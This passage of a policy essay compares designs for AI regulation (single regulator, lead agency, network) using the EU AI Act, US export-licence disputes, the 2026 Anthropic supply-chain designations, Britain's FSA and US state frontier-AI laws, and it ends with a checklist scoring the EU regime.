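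The AI Act's Article 81 procedure applies to one AI system at a time. An EU authority could not use it to label a whole company, as the Pentagon did, so a disagreement about one product would not automatically affect the rest of the company's business. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if the French and German defence ministries disagreed about an AI supplier, neither could use the procedure to take the matter to the Commission.

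### How American agencies settle disputes over export licences

In the United States, a 1995 executive order sets out how agencies resolve disagreements over export licences. The Commerce Department receives a company's application and, in most sensitive cases, refers it to the Defense, State and Energy departments. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through committees of increasingly senior officials.

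| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce refers the application | Commerce | 9 |
| Other departments recommend approval or refusal | Each department | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, from Commerce | 14 |
| A department may appeal | | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 |
| A department may appeal | | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 |
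| A department may appeal to the president | | 5 |

The stages total 90 days, by which time a case must be decided or sent to the president. Some periods, such as waiting for information from the applicant, do not count toward the limit. A department that recommends refusal must state its reasons in terms of the law and regulations. One that misses the 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection, so it cannot block a licence by not responding. Appeals above the Operating Committee need the signature of a senior Senate-confirmed official, which discourages departments from appealing cases they care little about.

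The applicant has no seat on any of the committees, and the file is confidential. Courts can do little to check the result because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review. The procedure therefore resolves disagreements between departments well, but it is less useful to a company that thinks all the departments are wrong.

### Would either procedure have helped in 2026?

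| | AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | Export licence disputes | Supply-chain designations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Six months, or 60 days for banned practices | 90 days, then the president | None for a final answer |
| Tie-breaker | The Commission | Votes of senior officials, then the president | Two courts, with only the Supreme Court above both |
| Duty to give reasons | The state that acts must describe the breach, the risk and the company's reply | A department that wants a refusal must cite its legal basis | A written finding, which the company received late |
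| Single record | One notification, sent to every state | One application file | Separate records in two courts |

A deadline would have had a limited effect. If the Pentagon had notified its measure on 3 March under a rule like Article 81, a decision would have been due on 3 September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The 90-day limit would have ended on 1 June. In the June episode, even the 90-day procedure would have been too slow. Counting from 12 June, the other departments could have waited until 21 July to give their first recommendation, three weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. When an order cuts off a working system, the agencies need a way to pause the order within days while they settle their disagreement.

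The licence procedure might not have applied to the June controls, because it starts when a company applies for a licence. It settles whether a particular export may go ahead, and a department can't use it to contest Commerce's decision to require licences.

The lack of a tie-breaker mattered more. The president could have settled the conflict between agencies, as he can under the export procedure, but he had already taken a position in his post of 27 February. The courts could decide whether each designation was lawful, but it wasn't their job to decide whether the NSA should keep using Mythos. The government had appealed Lin's interim ruling in April, and both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. That saved duplicate work, but the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of the 2018 statute doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit on the 2010 one.

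Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons late under both statutes. According to its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), the company received the written determination on 19 March, 16 days after it was dated and ten days after the company had sued. The 2018 statute allows an agency to delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and the majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. A month earlier, the same court had ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label Hesai a "Chinese military company". According to Lin's summary of that ruling, the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before applying such a label, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. Lin found no such need in Anthropic's case, partly because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude.

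A single record might have prevented some of the conflict. The two courts described the same software and the same remark about a military operation differently, and the government's explanation changed during the litigation. Under Article 79, the Pentagon would have had to set out Anthropic's arguments beside its own when it notified the other agencies. Before deciding whether to follow the Pentagon, those agencies could then have learned that the company denied having any access to installed models.

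The 2018 law that contains section 4713 also created an interagency process for such cases. A Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from the main security and purchasing agencies, can recommend that the government exclude a supplier. The supplier receives notice and has 30 days to respond, and the heads of homeland security, defence and intelligence then decide for their own parts of the government. Wiley found in April that the government had issued no exclusion order against Anthropic through this process. The process would have taken longer than the few days between Hegseth's post and the designations, and the three officials could still have disagreed. But their staff would have worked from the same file, and the intelligence agencies could have said that they wanted to keep the product.

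An agency that only uses a product has a weak position in all of these procedures. The Article 81 procedure includes market surveillance authorities and the company, but not a hospital or ministry that relies on the system. In an American licence dispute, the Defense Department would speak for the NSA, but in June 2026 the department was in court defending its decision to exclude the company whose model the NSA wanted.

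## Choosing between a single regulator, a lead agency and a network

The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the NSA could each act on a different view of Anthropic because none of the laws they used made one agency's view binding on the others. Lawmakers who want to avoid this can divide the work in three basic ways.

Lawmakers can create a single regulator that classifies AI risks and enforces the resulting duties in every industry. The EU's AI Office comes close to this for general-purpose models. They can instead name a lead agency whose classifications bind the sector regulators, much as the findings of American security agencies bind the FCC. Or they can keep a network of equally ranked regulators, each classifying and enforcing in its own field, with a coordinator who brings them together but can't overrule them. Britain's approach to AI is closest to a network.

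| Design | Gaps | Inconsistent interpretation | Regulatory arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single regulator | Fewer from lost messages and missing powers, more from thin knowledge of each industry | Much less, though its own inspectors may differ | Firms can't choose a regulator, but can still describe a product into a lower class |
| Lead agency | Fewer unclassified risks, but sector regulators may still lack power or staff | Less over the class, little change over the duties | Firms gain nothing from a regulator that reads the class loosely, but may gain from one that rarely inspects |
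| Network | Fewer where fields overlap, more where each regulator expects another to act | More | More, unless two regulators cover the same firm |

A lead agency also spreads its mistakes. If it wrongly puts a dangerous model in the lowest class, every sector regulator has to treat the model as harmless.

The illustrative split regime in the opening section gives a rough idea of the benefit of a merger. It dealt with 36% of the risks. A single regulator that classified equally well could match that by acting on only 40% of the risks it classified, because none would be lost between agencies. It could know each industry much less well than a specialist and still do better. But when two enforcers with independent failures covered every risk, the split regime dealt with 58%, and a single regulator would have to act on 64% of classified risks to match it. The benefit therefore depends heavily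 on whether merging would replace one enforcer for each risk or two.

### When a second agency is worth its cost

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in 1969, against reformers who have often treated it as waste. He described a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Airliners are reliable because engineers build in more than the minimum. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau adds that nobody could detect errors in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". Likewise, if only one body classifies AI models, there is no second classification to check its answer against.

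The analogy has a limit. A spare engine rarely hurts anyone, but a spare regulator can burden a harmless product. Suppose that an agency correctly flags 90% of dangerous AI systems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that a second agency is just as good and makes its mistakes independently. Out of 100 dangerous systems and 1,000 harmless ones, they would flag roughly these numbers:

| Who decides | Dangerous systems flagged | Harmless systems flagged |
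|---|---|---|
| One agency | 90 | 50 |
| Either of two agencies | 99 | 98 |
| Two agencies that must agree | 81 | 3 |

Letting either agency classify a system on its own makes sense when the risk is catastrophic and cheap to guard against. Requiring both to agree makes more sense when the resulting duties could ruin a firm. Neither rule helps much if both agencies rely on the same benchmark and so make the same mistakes.

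In *Designing Agencies* (2011), Gersen returns to the theory in his 2006 article on overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction. He asks whether one agency holds a power alone and whether that power covers the whole problem. Two agencies with the same power overlap. An "underlap", where no agency has power, is one cause of gaps. The program that finds software flaws in the earlier example falls in an underlap in Britain and the United States.

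Gersen points out that agencies sometimes disclaim authority instead of competing for it. The Environmental Protection Agency told the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. An unclear boundary can therefore lead to either a dispute over jurisdiction or a gap in regulation. Gersen suggests that Congress might leave a boundary unclear on purpose, so that agencies compete for jurisdiction by building expertise. That seems a poor approach for AI, because the agencies would be competing for the same small group of experts.

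Agencies also change their behaviour when they know another agency is watching the same risk. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models this with game theory, whereas earlier work had treated each agency's conduct as fixed. By Gersen's account, the model predicts that a second agency helps when the agencies' aims are far from the lawmakers' own. When their aims are close, a second agency can make things worse, because each leaves the work to the other. Suppose one enforcer would act on 70% of cases, but two enforcers would each relax and act, independently, on 45%. At least one of them would then act on 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, so the government would fund a second agency without covering more cases.

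Lawmakers can respond by threatening to cut the budget or jurisdiction of the agency that does worse. Competition for lawmakers' approval gives agencies a reason to catch more problems, whereas competition for fee-paying firms, which drew Countrywide to the thrift regulator, gives them a reason to overlook problems. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, suggest that more overlap might have stopped banks from choosing the weakest regulator. A bank gains little by leaving one supervisor if another with the same powers still oversees it.

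The main argument against overlapping authority is that people need to know which agency to blame. If an AI system supervised by three agencies harms a hospital patient, each agency can blame the other two. Gersen notes that American courts already lean towards a single agency, as the Supreme Court did in a case about coke-oven respirators, and that this makes overlap harder for Congress to use.

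### What agencies can agree among themselves

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, prefer coordination to merger in most cases, for three reasons. Congressional committees, agencies and industries all defend existing arrangements, so Congress rarely merges agencies. A president can't reorganise the government on a large scale without Congress. And a merger may leave the same disputes to continue inside the new agency. The Department of Homeland Security combined the work of more than 40 agencies after the attacks of September 2001, yet disputes over who investigates drug trafficking continued, and government auditors warned that these disputes could endanger officers.

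Freeman and Rossi rank the duties that a law can place on an agency to involve another one. From weakest to strongest, with their American examples:

1. The agency may consult. Pesticide law allows the Environmental Protection Agency to ask other agencies about a new product.
2. The agency must consult. Before a major project, federal agencies have to ask the wildlife agencies whether it threatens a protected species.
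3. The agency must answer in public. When the agriculture secretary comments on a draft pesticide rule within 30 days, the Environmental Protection Agency has to publish the comment and its reply.
4. The agency must follow the advice unless it can justify refusing. FERC may reject other agencies' recommendations on a hydropower licence only if they conflict with its legal duties, and it has to publish its findings.
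5. The agency needs the other's consent. The Interior Department can't issue rules on coal-mining waste without the Environmental Protection Agency's approval.

The legal wording of a duty doesn't settle how strong it is. On paper, the wildlife agencies only give an opinion, but an agency that ignores it risks penalties and losing in court, so in practice the opinion works almost like a veto.

The fourth duty suits a split AI regime. A sector regulator would follow the lead agency's classification unless it published a good reason not to, so errors could be corrected without each regulator redoing the classification. Britain could easily adopt the third duty. If the AI Security Institute told the Financial Conduct Authority about a weakness in a model that banks use, the authority would have to say how it was responding, in confidence if publication would help attackers.

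Most coordination in Washington rests on memoranda of understanding, in which agencies write down who will do what. Courts generally can't enforce these agreements, and agencies may sign one and then neglect it for years. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed a memorandum in 2006, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A second agreement in 2009 named a lead agency for each kind of project, set timelines and required a single record. The failure of an AI memorandum would be harder to notice. Companies waiting for permits complained about the delay, but a company whose risky product falls between two agencies has no reason to report the gap.

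Joint rules bind agencies more tightly. When the environmental and road safety agencies wrote vehicle standards together, they pooled data, formed joint technical teams and examined each other's models. The road safety agency revised its model in response to the environmental agency's research, but both agencies kept their own models. Freeman and Rossi also see joint work as a defence against industry pressure, because a lobbyist has to win over two agencies instead of one. The defence fails if each agency has a veto, because the lobbyist then has to win over only the weaker one.

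### Britain's single financial regulator

Britain tried the single-regulator design in finance. In May 1997 the new Labour government announced that it would combine nine regulators, including the Bank of England's banking supervision arm. The resulting Financial Services Authority (FSA) received its full legal powers in December 2001.

The merger fixed several problems. A group that sold insurance, loans and investments had previously dealt with several regulators, each with its own rules and a partial view of the business. The FSA gave such groups one licence and one rulebook, and customers got one ombudsman. A British bank could no longer switch to a more lenient domestic regulator, as the American lender Countrywide did in 2007, although it could still compare regulation in London with that in New York or Frankfurt.

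But the FSA supervised only individual firms, while the Bank of England looked after the financial system and the Treasury controlled public money. A memorandum of understanding set out their roles, according to The In-House Lawyer. The government that took office in 2010 thought the worst flaw in this arrangement was that no single institution was responsible for the stability of the whole system.

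The mortgage bank Northern Rock exposed the problem. It depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which dried up in August 2007. In September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had put the bank on the lightest supervisory regime and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

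The FSA's own auditors found that it had too little contact with Northern Rock, too little oversight by managers and too few staff on the case, according to *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008). None of these failings involved another agency, as the FSA alone held the classification, the legal power and the files. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the supervision had not been acceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better work would have changed the outcome, according to Langton's *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (2008).

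In July 2010 the Treasury said that the three authorities had failed to spot the dangers building up, to reduce them in time or to deal adequately with the crisis (Parallel Parliament, 2010). George Osborne, the chancellor, said that "when the crunch came no one knew who was in charge" (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn). He had a political interest in blaming his predecessors' system, but his diagnosis fits the facts. Each authority could see part of the risk from a debt boom across many banks, and none was required to act on that risk.

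The UK government abolished the Financial Services Authority in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, inside the Bank of England, took over supervising the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising how they treat customers. As the government had proposed in its 2010 consultation, a new Financial Policy Committee became responsible for finding and responding to risks across the whole financial system, a job nobody had held before. The reform created a new boundary, because large banks now answer to two regulators. To settle conflicts between them, Parliament let the Prudential Regulation Authority stop the Financial Conduct Authority from taking action that would threaten financial stability.

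Other countries' experience suggests that the structure of financial regulation mattered less than reformers on either side believed. When the 2008 financial crisis began, the United States had many regulators and Britain had one, and both governments had to rescue large banks. Australia and the Netherlands had each separated the supervision of banks' safety from customer protection, but the Dutch government had to rescue several institutions while no major Australian bank failed.

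A single AI regulator would face the FSA's internal problem as well as its external one. The FSA had to handle daily complaints about mis-sold products while also monitoring the soundness of banks, where problems can stay hidden until a crisis. An AI regulator would have to weigh complaints about chatbots against the small chance of a catastrophe. The AI Office, which polices copyright as well as systemic risk, could protect its 36 evaluators by giving them a separate budget and forbidding managers to move them to other cases.

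### The California, New York and Illinois laws

While Congress debates, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Each of these states divides the work between several bodies, as would the FRONTIER Act, a bill that six House members from both parties introduced in July 2026.

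| Law or bill | Who updates the definitions | Who receives incident reports | Who sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | The legislature, while a new office in the Department of Financial Services writes detailed rules | The new office, within 72 hours | State attorney general |
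| Illinois, SB 315 | The legislature | State officials | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | An under secretary of commerce, by regulation | The under secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | State attorneys general, under the draft that preceded the bill |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. California's arrangement has a small version of the problem that left Texas gas plants without power. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but can't sue. The law allows it to pass them to the attorney general, who can sue, but doesn't require it to. Sending every report to both would fix this at almost no cost.

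The laws also differ in who can update their definitions. In California a technical department can recommend a change, but only the legislature can make it. This protects developers from sudden changes but risks leaving the threshold years out of date. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would let an official change the threshold by regulation. The bill and California's law both start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The hypothetical model in the earlier example took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would trigger systemic-risk duties in Europe but fall below both American thresholds.

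From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in a state law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor offers some of the insurance that Landau wanted, without the state having to hire the staff. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to retain auditors that the Commerce Department licenses. But if developers can choose among licensed auditors, they can shop for a lenient one, much as banks did with their regulators. The department could counter this by assigning auditors or by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of the work.

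### What Congress and the White House might choose

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. A document from Trahan's office said that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards.

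This is a lead-agency design with as many as 50 enforcers. One federal definition would stop a developer from facing a different test in every state, but the state attorneys general could still disagree about how it applies. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, and lawyers could argue for years over what is foreseeable. With penalties of up to $1 million a day, a developer would care a great deal which state sued first. A rule that one state leads each case on behalf of the others would help.

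Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Landau's argument supports him on one point. If the federal agency did its job badly, no state could compensate with its own law. The three-year limit partly answers this objection, because states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed the block. But a developer could train several generations of models under a weak rule before any state could act.

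Congress hasn't even agreed on which department should classify AI risk. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, since it has national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. The Department of Commerce has more experience with AI companies, but it is less independent of them because part of its job is to promote American industry.

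Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A power to block training only works if the agency that judges the risk can also give the order quickly, so the proposal points towards a single regulator for models. Sector regulators couldn't do this, because a model in training isn't yet used in any sector.

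David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He has a point about the design, whatever Amodei's motives, because large developers would have only one agency to influence and would know far more than its staff. The usual remedy is to give a separate body, such as an inspector general with security-cleared technical staff, the power to check the regulator's decisions.

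The White House task force on "super intelligence" may instead recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, planned to start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries, Curi reports. The task force is split between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who have encouraged some oversight, and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who worry that rules would slow developers or reduce competition.

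Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is supposed to bring the group together as the new "AI czar". His main job is the best American example of a network with a strong coordinator, and it suggests that a coordinator can't settle everything. Congress gave the director considerable control over the intelligence agencies' budgets and staff, but Freeman and Rossi note that the director still had to negotiate with the Pentagon's intelligence units. These include the NSA, the classifier under Executive Order 14409.

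Dividing the rules among agencies would work best for uses such as lending, where an agency already inspects the firms and knows the business. It would work badly for regulating the models themselves, unless the task force also gives one agency power over developers and requires it to warn the others. A middle course would be to make the Commerce Department the lead agency for classifying models, require sector regulators to follow its findings or publish their reasons for not doing so, and leave each use to the regulator that knows it.

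### A checklist for judging a split regime

The questions below apply to any law or bill that separates classification from enforcement. The right-hand column applies them to the EU AI Act as it stood in early December 2026. A score of 2 means that the Act deals with the problem, 1 that it partly deals with it, and 0 that it leaves the problem mostly open.

| Question | Case and the step it illustrates | EU score |
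|---|---|---|
| Would two people who apply the test to the same product get the same answer? | Europe's 28 counts of essential operators (writing the test) | 1: the list is fixed, but the opt-out turns on "significant" risk |
| Does someone have to update the test by a set date? | The power grid's 2012 criteria (writing the test) | 1: yearly for the list of uses, no timetable for the 10²⁵ line |
| Does the class create duties that a firm can contest in court? | MetLife (legal force) | 2: yes |
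| Does the enforcer learn of every classified case? | Texas gas facilities (passing it on) | 1: there is a register, but firms list themselves |
| Does every enforcer have the legal power to act? | The water memorandum (passing it on) | 1: the Act provides it, but only nine states had named both authorities by June |
| Does every enforcer have enough staff? | Pipeline security's single employee (passing it on) | 0: 36 evaluators for models, and no standard for national staffing |
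| Would anyone notice a lenient enforcer? | State and federal bank examiners (applying it alike) | 0: strict decisions spread to other states, lenient ones go unexamined |
| Would a firm lose more than it gained by moving or renaming a product? | Countrywide (stopping evasion) | 1: moving helps little, but small firms face low fines for a false opt-out |
| Can someone order a shared supplier to fix a fault? | Cloud companies and banks (shared suppliers) | 2: the AI Office can, for models |
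| Does a warning from one industry reach the others in time? | The string that defeats a model's safeguards (shared models) | 0: nobody has to warn the bank when the grid program fails |
| Does a dispute between agencies have a deadline and a final judge? | Anthropic's designations (settling disputes) | 2: the Commission decides within six months |

The EU scores 11 out of 22, but the total matters less than the items on which it scores zero, because even a perfect procedure for disputes doesn't help when no inspector has time to examine a dangerous program.

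All three figures could rise from zero without a new law. National governments can hire inspectors, and the European AI Board can run the trial with identical case files. The AI Office could ask developers which banks, hospitals and grid operators depend on their models, and agree in advance with sector regulators on how to warn those organisations.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers a model for that last task. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a vocabulary for describing accidents, so nobody has to negotiate what terms mean during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file advance plans for responding to given scenarios. A public body would then look for plans that clash and scenarios that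 nobody has covered. The registry is untested, and firms may write plans that commit them to very little. Even so, a gap such as having nobody assigned to alert hospitals would be much easier to fix before an incident than during one.
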